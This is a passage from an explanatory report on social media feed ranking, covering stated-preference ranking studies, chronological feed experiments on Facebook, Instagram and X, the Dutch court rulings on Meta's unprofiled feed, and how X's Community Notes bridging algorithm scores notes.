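| Anger felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Happiness felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Share of all tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Reader wants such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

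The last row improved automatically, because the researchers selected tweets by that answer. About two-thirds of the fall in anger came from the pool of tweets they selected from, and the same is true of hostility. About half of the pool came from the calmer chronological timeline, so ten tweets drawn at random would have averaged roughly 0.45 for anger expressed, compared with 0.55 for the engagement timeline and 0.40 for the tweets chosen using people's answers. The answers account for the remaining third. They made a much clearer difference to happiness, where a random draw would have scored slightly below the engagement timeline.

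The researchers had users' real answers, whereas a platform would also have to predict most of them, which survey models do only roughly. But a platform can choose from thousands of posts instead of 20.

The stated-preference timeline had the side effect of showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. This was almost the only reason it was less partisan than the engagement timeline. Such tweets made up 16% of political tweets in the engagement timeline, 11% in the chronological one, and a still smaller share in the stated-preference one. The opponents' tweets in the engagement timeline often made readers angry, however.

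Participants objected mainly to hostility towards their own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement timeline and 33% in the stated-preference one. Readers' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

The second version dealt with much of this by taking half a point off hostile tweets. A hostile tweet that someone wanted still ranked above any tweet they felt indifferent about, so the penalty mostly affected the order of tweets that had received the same answer. The share attacking the reader's opponents fell to 17%, with no loss in average ratings and no increase in exposure to the reader's own side. The ratings may have missed some loss, because the question had only three possible answers and participants may have preferred some of the hostile tweets to others they had also marked "yes".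 The researchers chose to penalise hostility themselves, rather than deriving the penalty from participants' answers.

### Feeds that young adults arranged by hand

The participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* produced more politically balanced feeds. They were 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, and the researchers interviewed them in late 2024 after a screening survey. In the survey, people had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving that type of content one coin or none, so the study can't show how common it is for people's engagement to differ from their stated preferences.

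Each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They arranged a feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts and could discard any they thought unsuitable. The researchers compared the result with a feed that ranked the posts by their engagement on Facebook.

The researchers compared the feeds using rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two rankings are and gives most weight to the top places. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed significantly less than random feeds did. If participants had ignored whatever attracts engagement, their feeds would have overlapped with it about as much as random ones, so they must have tended to demote or discard the posts with the most engagement. Some of this may reflect politics, because the engagement feed leaned right and the participants' feeds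 leaned left.

Participants also put more trustworthy sources near the top, while their mix of left-wing and right-wing sources was similar to the engagement feed's. One placed Fox News next to CNN so the reader would see more than one kind of content. Four of the 20 participants produced feeds that resembled the engagement feed. Two were deliberately thinking like a social media company, and the other two wanted trustworthy news but did not know which sources to trust.

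### Why the results on echo chambers differ

The two studies used different material. Milli and colleagues used tweets from participants' own timelines, where about half of the political tweets came from the reader's side and far fewer from the other. Twitter had also chosen many of these tweets for their predicted engagement, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The study of young adults used a pool that the researchers had balanced, which made a mixed feed easy to assemble.

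They also answered different questions. Suppose someone wants two of every ten political posts to come from the other side, but likes each post from their own side a little more. If they rate posts one at a time and the ten highest-rated go into the feed, it may contain none from the other side. If they arrange the whole feed, they can include two. The Twitter participants rated posts one at a time, so they had no way to ask for balance.

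The young adults were also choosing for a fictional 18-year-old, and people may think someone else ought to read opposing views without wanting to read them themselves. With only 20 participants, 30% of them independents, the study is weak evidence about what most users would choose.

Platforms mostly survey people about single posts, so the Twitter result is the better guide to what their current methods would do. The curation study suggests that asking users a different question could produce a different feed, but it does not show that ranking by existing survey answers would keep feeds politically mixed.

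The effect of ranking by stated preference may also depend on the type of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and co-authors, in which such ranking reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli's team suggests that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, so asking them to reflect would not remove that preference.

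### Can people's answers be trusted?

People may answer survey questions in ways that make them look good. The curation study used fictional users partly to avoid this, but that made the answers less informative about what participants wanted for themselves. The Twitter audit provides better evidence against this concern. Participants who wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected tweets attacking their opponents, yet such tweets were almost as common in the stated-preference timeline as in the engagement one. The wish to look good may still have influenced some answers, especially to questions about accuracy or balance, where the respectable answer is obvious.

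Participants in a study also give up nothing when they answer. They can say "yes" to a long article on water policy without having to read it. The ten coins partly fixed this, because a coin spent on one post was not available for another, but participants still did not have to give up any time. Clicking takes little effort too, so this is a reason to test answers against longer use rather than to prefer clicks. Neither study tested this, but Facebook's experiments with survey predictions did, and the results depended on the question.

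### Does behaviour show what people really want?

Economists often trust what people choose more than what they say. On that view, someone who says they dislike political quarrels but reads them every evening actually likes them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why a platform can't safely infer from heavy use that users want more. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host takes it away. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

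Expected items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. An item is worth v while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The first part of each formula covers the time the person wanted to spend, and the second covers the time after they wanted to stop.

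Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, and that two changes to the feed each lengthen the session from 10 items to 14:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile items | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Items that are harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart. If p rises above about 0.83, the expected benefit becomes negative and the user, whose sessions had only grown longer until then, stops opening the app.

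In this model, return visits are more informative than time spent, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit. A person would come back to either of the changed feeds, although one is worth seven times as much to them as the other.

The model assumes, but does not prove, that reflective preferences are the real ones. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment also counts would calculate the benefit differently. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that behaviour is ambiguous even for a platform that cares only about its users, so such a platform needs other evidence, such as survey answers.

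Different kinds of behaviour also point in different directions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, give detailed results from the survey of 715 X users mentioned earlier. They correlated people's stated values with the values expressed in posts they had engaged with:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
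| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Reposts and likes therefore agree fairly well with what people say they value, but replies hardly agree with it at all. The result for replies is uncertain, because they made up only 6.8% of engagement in a dataset of 961 actions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* adds that people may not want a feed that matches their personal values.

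Another problem with engagement totals is that they may reflect other people's tastes. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing opponents received more likes and retweets than those engaging with them constructively. In surveys, the broader public, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets. This could happen even if everyone's behaviour matched their survey answers, because the people who like senators' tweets may differ from the broader public.

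### Ratings of single posts miss the session

People can rate every item highly and still regret the session, as with YouTube's star ratings. The Twitter participants rated tweets outside an ordinary session, so their answers could not show when they would have wanted to stop reading.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the timing and wording of a question could help show when a user wants to stop. Once the user's reflective self has had enough, another video has no value to it, so a user asked at that moment whether the video was worth their time should say no, but could still say yes if asked whether it matched their interests. However, a platform that used the answer about time only to choose the next video might show a different video when the user wanted to leave.

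Surveys about a longer period can capture regret that ratings of single posts miss. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers surveyed participants every week for two months while comparing three ways of ranking posts. None of the three used stated preferences, but the same design could test a feed that uses them.

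## Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, without predicting what users will click on or value. Critics of engagement ranking often call for its return, and researchers have compared it with ranked feeds in experiments lasting from ten days to several years.

A user switched to a chronological feed still follows the same accounts, and the people who run those accounts still write for everyone else's ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues add that platforms usually keep some quality filters and rules for variety, so the feeds in these experiments are often only roughly chronological. But besides predicted engagement, the switch also removes much of the weight on quality, any predictions of survey answers and, on X, all posts recommended from accounts the user doesn't follow.

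### Early tests at Facebook and Twitter

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, roughly a million people. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021), quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm*, reports that people hid 50% more posts. They also saw more from Facebook Groups and twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented. Facebook normally demoted such posts heavily because users kept complaining about them.

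Advertising revenue nevertheless rose. According to Kantrowitz, people spent more time scrolling through the feed to find something interesting, and so passed more advertisements. Total time on Facebook could still have fallen if they did less of other things there, such as reading comments.

The test was too short to support Techdirt's argument against the claim that Facebook always puts profit first. Techdirt pointed out that the company kept its ranking despite the extra revenue. But if people see 10% more advertisements per minute and spend 10% less time, they see slightly fewer advertisements in total. Time spent was still falling on the last day of the test, and Techdirt concedes that annoyed users might eventually leave.

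Twitter ran a much longer test, keeping a random group of users on a chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that this group had nearly two million daily active accounts. Its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with ranking, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who take the figure from an early version of Bandy and Lazovich's *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (2023). The data come from November 2021, about five years after the experiment began, so the drop was not a brief reaction to an unfamiliar feed.

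Bandy and Lazovich studied insults and targeted cursing that did not break Twitter's rules. The share of such posts was about 8% higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. But people with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts overall, so their total exposure was about a third lower (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). The chronological feed was therefore more abusive per post but less abusive per day.

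Twitter used the same experiment to measure which politicians benefited from ranking. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left.

### The 2020 election study

The best-known test took place during the 2020 US presidential election, in a partnership between Meta and outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The researchers recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of people's feeds. From September 24 to December 23, randomly chosen participants had a chronological feed while the others kept the default one.

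Average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The Facebook figure is far larger than the 3% in the 2018 test, probably in part because this study lasted three months rather than ten days. The volunteers were also heavy users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) reports that the comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user in the United States.

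Participants with a chronological feed spent some of the lost time on rival platforms. Over the whole study, they spent about 2.2 more hours on TikTok (a 36% increase) and 5.6 more on YouTube (a 20% increase). The experiment therefore measured how much user time a company loses when it drops ranking and its rivals don't. If a law made every platform drop ranking at once, users would have fewer ranked feeds to move to, and each company might lose less.

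People also saw more political content in the chronological feeds on both Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences replaced them.

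Facebook's ranking combined predictions of comments and reactions, which tend to favour quarrels, with scores that demoted unreliable sources. Removing both would make the feed more civil but less trustworthy.

Guess and colleagues had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization and to leave people knowing less about the campaign. However, participants with the two feeds did not differ significantly in political knowledge, likelihood of voting, polarization on issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

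By the approximation used earlier for Facebook's well-being survey, a study that split 23,000 people into two equal groups could detect an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations. Unequal groups, weighting and skipped surveys would all raise that threshold. The study makes a large effect unlikely, but it could have missed one of the usual size, since ranking changes typically move such attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

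Three months may also be too short for political attitudes to change, and participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Michael Wagner, an academic appointed to observe the collaboration, called its studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more specific objection a year later in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, including the boost for trusted publishers described earlier, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook had temporarily altered to show less news from unreliable sources.

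Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much this mattered. They found that the untrustworthy share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from election day, November 3, until early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than without it, which is the same as saying that it was 69% higher in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and affected the entire experiment, then compared with Facebook's usual algorithm the chronological feed would have had

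1.69 × 0.76 ≈ 1.29

times the untrustworthy share, or 29% more instead of 69%.

This probably exaggerates the correction. The experiment had been running for almost six weeks by election day, and the supply of false claims may also have changed after the vote. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content by ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues defined it by whether an account had repeatedly drawn reports. The objection weakens the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, but even the full correction doesn't reverse it.

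Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That general caution was fair, but readers could not have learned from it that the algorithm had changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers register their plans in advance while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company could in principle improve its feed while outsiders are studying it.

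The objection is weaker against the null results on attitudes. Participants' feeds differed substantially in civility, politics and reliability, but their attitudes did not measurably diverge. The contrast might have been somewhat different if the comparison had used Facebook's ordinary algorithm, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments removed ranking for people who already had it, and Twitter's experiment withheld it from one group while other users received it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also turned ranking on for people who had been using a chronological feed. They could do this without X's cooperation because users can choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab.

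In July 2023 the researchers recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. They asked which feed each person normally used, then randomly assigned everyone to the chronological or algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had mostly or always complied. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the rest.

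| Outcome | Algorithm turned on (1,206 people) | Algorithm turned off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
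| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who kept their usual feed, and the last row covers only participants who shared their account names. Turning the algorithm on raised a combined index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and turning it off lowered the index by 0.06, though the second effect was not quite statistically significant.

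Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That is roughly equivalent to one person in eight answering one point further to the right on a five-point question. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off changed affective polarization, party loyalty or well-being.

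Turning the algorithm off had no political effect, and a small sample can't explain this, because three times as many people took part in that half of the study. Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is whom people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and more conservative posts than the chronological one, and people who tried it began following conservative activists. They still follow those accounts when they return to the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been given the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

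If that is right, Facebook's algorithm could have influenced people's politics years before the 2020 study, through the friends, pages and groups it led them to. Three months without the algorithm would not undo that, so the study's null results do not rule out political influence. The explanation is plausible but not proved. People who had chosen the chronological tab may respond differently to an algorithm from people who never left the default. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

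The results also come from one platform during one summer. X's owner, its ranking formula and the mix of people posting on it affect what its algorithm promotes. The Facebook, Instagram and X experiments consistently support a narrower finding, that switching between a ranked and a chronological feed did not measurably change how people felt about the other political side.

Experiments on individuals can miss effects on the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a chronological feed for an entire network and found that the debate split less sharply into separate camps. This result comes from a model rather than from users, so it shows only what a system-wide change might do.

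### A poor test of ranking by stated preference

The experiments do not show how much of the lost time and activity came from removing engagement predictions, because the chronological feeds also removed most of the other functions of a ranking system. A platform that ranked by survey answers would keep many of these functions, since it could still demote spam, recommend posts from strangers and choose the best of several thousand candidates.

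The same problem affects conclusions about quality. Cunningham and colleagues list two studies, the Twitter experiment and the election study, in which chronological feeds had a larger share of low-quality content. They note that the ranked feed in both studies included measures of quality, so these results don't show that engagement predictions improve a feed. To test whether they do, a company would have to change only the weight on those predictions. Trials that reorder posts through browser extensions, such as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), come closer to doing this.

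A chronological feed is also biased toward people who post often. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 40 times. The five busiest accounts would write 200 of the day's 295 posts, or 68%, though nobody asked for that proportion. Ranked feeds usually limit this imbalance. X, for example, lowers the score of a second post by the same author. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* makes this point about Facebook, where a purely chronological feed would combine every post from every group and page with friends' comments and apply "no penalty" to hyperactive attention seekers.

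People can adapt to a chronological feed by following fewer accounts, but they have little reason to do so during a three-month experiment. Some of the dissatisfaction in the Facebook studies may come from the lists of groups and pages that people built up while an algorithm was filtering their posts. However, Twitter's users had years to prune their lists and still saw far fewer posts.

Posts by news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed on X in 2023 and 11.3% of the ranked one, according to Gauthier and colleagues. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a week on each timeline and also found less news in the ranked one, but of higher quality. It found that switching timelines affected people's behaviour more than their opinions of the platform.

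The most direct evidence on whether chronological feeds show people more of what they say they want comes from the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. Readers said they wanted the chronological timeline's tweets about as much as the engagement timeline's, and much less than tweets chosen using their own survey answers.

### The European right to an unprofiled feed

Facebook did not adopt the feed it tested in 2018, and ranking remains the default on all three platforms. Each offers a chronological option, but the companies have not always made it easy to find or keep. Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules* reports that in 2025 Instagram's chronological option was hidden behind the app's logo and Facebook's was in a separate menu.

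In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict an individual's interests or behaviour. The act also requires them to let users select and change such options easily. That version need not be chronological. A platform could in principle satisfy the profiling rule by ranking posts with a quality score that is the same for every viewer, such as Pinterest's average ratings of visual appeal.

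Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta under these provisions in September 2025, shortly before a national election. Its main complaint was that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that on October 2 the Amsterdam District Court found a violation and ordered Meta to preserve the user's choice. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the judge reasoned that someone who moves between sections of an app has not decided to give up the feed they selected, and that repeatedly asking users to choose causes "choice fatigue".

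The order also required Meta to make the option directly accessible from several screens within two weeks or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said the work would take six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users were to wait until mid-March while Meta fixed technical faults. Most Dutch users can now choose between the feed Meta builds from their profile and a chronological feed of accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom (2026).

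Before the appeal was heard, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it broke the law, but said it still disagreed and would contest the matter in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), issued on March 10, upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It had also complained that people who choose the unprofiled feed lose useful functions, but the judges did not consider this because the group had made no claim based on it. The law may therefore protect access to the unprofiled feed without ensuring that it is as good to use as the profiled one.

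Bits of Freedom announced in May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. That court will decide only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, and it had not ruled when Fabbri wrote at the end of July. If Meta wins, Dutch users could be returned to the version available in the rest of the EU. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had not issued guidance on how accessible the option must be. Meta argues that European regulators, rather than national courts, should decide the question.

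It is also unclear how many people want a chronological feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 24% were already using X's in 2023. Only a few percent of people use most other controls over ranking, and the difference is perhaps because X put the chronological and algorithmic tabs side by side. The share among all X users is probably lower than 24%, since the study included only fairly active users and those on the chronological feed used X more often than the rest.

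No comparable figure is public for Facebook or Instagram. In August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to help it learn, among other things, how often people switch to a feed not based on profiling. Under the Dutch ruling, Meta must preserve users' choice of feed in the Netherlands, but not elsewhere in the EU. If Meta disclosed how many people in each place use the chronological feed, outsiders could estimate how much of the low uptake is due to users' preferences and how much to the app's design.

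## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. It would place a post with five hundred likes from each of two parties' supporters above one with a thousand from a single party's, although both have the same number of likes. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) quote an early definition of it as ranking that rewards behaviour that produces "positive interactions across diverse audiences", even on divisive subjects. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn developed the general idea in a 2023 paper on bridging systems, which covers recommender systems and governance as well as ranking.

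The best-documented example is Community Notes, in which X's users write short notes adding context to posts they consider misleading. According to X, a note appears publicly under a post if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun much of the calculation. The algorithm scores notes to determine which ones appear, and does not rank the posts in anyone's feed.

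Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and at first displayed notes that at least 84% of raters had marked helpful. But contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own side and reject the rest, so a note could be displayed because most of its raters were on the same side as its writer. Twitter switched to a bridging model on February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

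Before the switch, Twitter surveyed users who were not contributors. Democrats found notes chosen by the bridging models about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. Twitter used this survey to select its algorithm, so the figures may overstate that algorithm's advantage. Agreement among contributors also did not guarantee agreement among readers, since nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful but only about half of Republicans did.

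### From a draft to a set of ratings

Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn a minimum "Rating Impact" score by rating other people's notes before they can write their own (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing the Auditors*). The score rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five end up with the status "Not Helpful".

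Since July 2025, people have also been able to submit notes written by AI. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human contributors still rate the notes.

Raters say whether a note provides helpful context, and the system converts "Helpful" to 1, "Somewhat Helpful" to 0.5 and "Not Helpful" to 0. This asks for a stated judgment, as does Facebook's question about whether a post was worth the user's time, but unlike Facebook's surveys it mostly reaches people who choose to answer. X occasionally shows notes to randomly chosen users to get less self-selected ratings, but Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) calculate in *Two Fault Lines* that the most active 10% of raters supply 61.5% of all ratings.

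### The model behind the score

A high rating may mean that the note is good, that the rater is generous, or that the note attacks someone the rater dislikes. The model separates these possibilities by treating each rating as a sum:

Predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean accounts for contributors' general tendency to give high ratings, and rater leniency accounts for how much more or less generous one person is than the rest. The last term accounts for partisan approval. Each rater and each note has a position on a single line with zero in the middle, and the term multiplies the two positions, so it is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Note helpfulness is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

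The model infers whether users are on the left or right from the ratings alone, giving similar numbers to people who rate the same notes alike. Whether the left or the right gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

To fit the model, a computer starts with rough values for all these numbers, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusts the numbers repeatedly to make the following total as small as possible:

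Total = squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (squares of the mean, leniency and helpfulness terms) + 0.03 × (squares of the viewpoint terms)

The last two parts are penalties that keep the numbers from growing large when there is little evidence. X refits the model every hour on about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). Each note and each rater has two numbers, so there are about 9 million numbers to estimate.

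Recommender systems have long used this method to personalize recommendations. A film service, for example, would use the viewpoint product to find films that suit each customer. Community Notes instead sets the product aside and keeps the helpfulness term, which is the same for everyone. The resulting score is similar to Pinterest's average ratings of visual appeal, except that it corrects for who gave the ratings.

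### Two notes with the same share of praise

Suppose 50 people rate each of two notes. Forty have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1. The overall mean plus each rater's leniency is 0.2, so a "Helpful" rating is 0.8 above that baseline and a "Not Helpful" rating is 0.2 below it.

| | "Helpful" from the 40 | "Helpful" from the 10 | Share "Helpful" | Note helpfulness | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
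| Note A | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Note B | 32 | 8 | 80% | 0.47 | 0.07 |

A simple vote can't tell these notes apart. Note A's ratings average 0.8 above the baseline on one side and 0.2 below it on the other. Without penalties, the midpoint, 0.3, would count as helpfulness because it is the appeal common to both sides, and half the gap between the sides, 0.5, would count as viewpoint. Note B's ratings average 0.6 above the baseline on both sides, so the full 0.6 would count as helpfulness. The table shows the values with penalties, holding the raters' own numbers fixed. Only note B's score is above the 0.40 that X requires.

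This works even when one side is larger than the other. Ten people on the smaller side were enough to show that note A's appeal was partisan, although they were outnumbered four to one.

### Why the penalties differ

The penalty on the helpfulness terms is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint terms, which matters most when all the ratings come from one side. Suppose the ten raters with a viewpoint of −1 never see note A, leaving 40 "Helpful" ratings from the other side. These ratings are equally consistent with a note that would help everyone and a note that appeals only to that side, so the penalties determine which explanation the model uses.

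If both penalties were at the heavier level, the model would split the praise equally, with 0.36 for helpfulness and 0.36 for viewpoint. The actual penalty on viewpoint is lighter, so viewpoint gets 0.64 and helpfulness only 0.13. More praise from the same side would hardly help, because the helpfulness score would level off at about 0.13 however many people joined in, so the note needs approval from the other side.

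Wojcik and colleagues chose this design because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. The design therefore misses good notes that only one side has rated, because the model treats them as partisan until someone from the other side rates them too.

### What a note must pass

To appear under a post, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. The viewpoint limit blocks a note that leans heavily to one side, even if its helpfulness score is high enough. The note must also have at least five ratings, with a minimum surplus of "Helpful" over "Not Helpful" ones, and pass further filters, some of which use the reasons that raters tick. A note with a helpfulness score below about −0.05 is marked "Not Helpful". Notes with helpfulness scores between the two thresholds keep the status "Needs More Ratings", as most do. In Andreou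 and Sirivianos's data, X displayed 10.85% of notes that had at least five ratings.

The system also filters raters. In the original version, Twitter fitted the model once to give each note a provisional status, then removed raters whose early ratings matched that status less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written poorly rated notes. This excluded about half of all raters and ratings. Twitter then fitted the model again to get the final scores.

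X holds a successful note in a preview state for 30 to 60 minutes before displaying it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how a displayed note can disappear as new ratings arrive, and can later return. A note's status locks when the note is two weeks old.

### The volume effect

The heavier penalty also makes the helpfulness score depend on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte derives the relation

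Note helpfulness = average residual × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings. The residual is the part of a rating left over after subtracting the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint product. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings whose residual is zero, and real ratings have to outweigh them.

A note with an average residual of 0.8 therefore reaches 0.40 after 9 ratings, because 0.8 × 9 ÷ 17.97 is just over 0.40. A note averaging 0.5 needs 36 ratings, one averaging 0.45 needs 72, and one averaging exactly 0.40 never reaches 0.40.

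This protects the system against luck and against a few friends rating a note together, but it makes the score depend partly on how much attention a note gets. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the main model's other conditions but scored below 0.40. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But among the notes in this third that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

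Some of these notes did not deserve to be displayed, since a high average from a few early ratings may not last. Laprevotte proposes a rule that displays a note when its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X had already displayed. In a replay of past ratings, 34.1% of the extra notes this rule admitted early no longer passed it when their status locked.

The volume effect also puts small language communities at a disadvantage. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and that X displayed 7.76% of the Greek notes. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate of 10.85%. X evidently displayed a smaller share of Greek notes because too few people rated them, not because of the bridging rule itself.

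### How praise can lower a score

Another "Helpful" rating can reduce a note's score, because the score is a kind of average. The note with nine ratings and an average residual of 0.8 has residuals that add up to 7.2, so its score is 7.2 ÷ 17.97, or 0.401, just enough to qualify. Now a very lenient rater, whose baseline is 0.65, marks it "Helpful". The residual for that rating is only 0.35, so the new score is 7.55 ÷ 18.97, or 0.398, and the note no longer qualifies. Giving little weight to praise from someone who praises almost everything makes sense, but counting it against the note is harder to justify.

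Praise from a strong partisan can also lower a note's helpfulness score. If support is stronger among raters closer to the note's side, the model attributes more of the note's earlier praise to the raters' viewpoints and less to its helpfulness.

Laprevotte's rule avoids both problems by adding up support instead of averaging it, so a rating above the rater's baseline can never count against a note. But a small group of coordinated accounts could promote notes more easily under this rule.

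### A second scoring model

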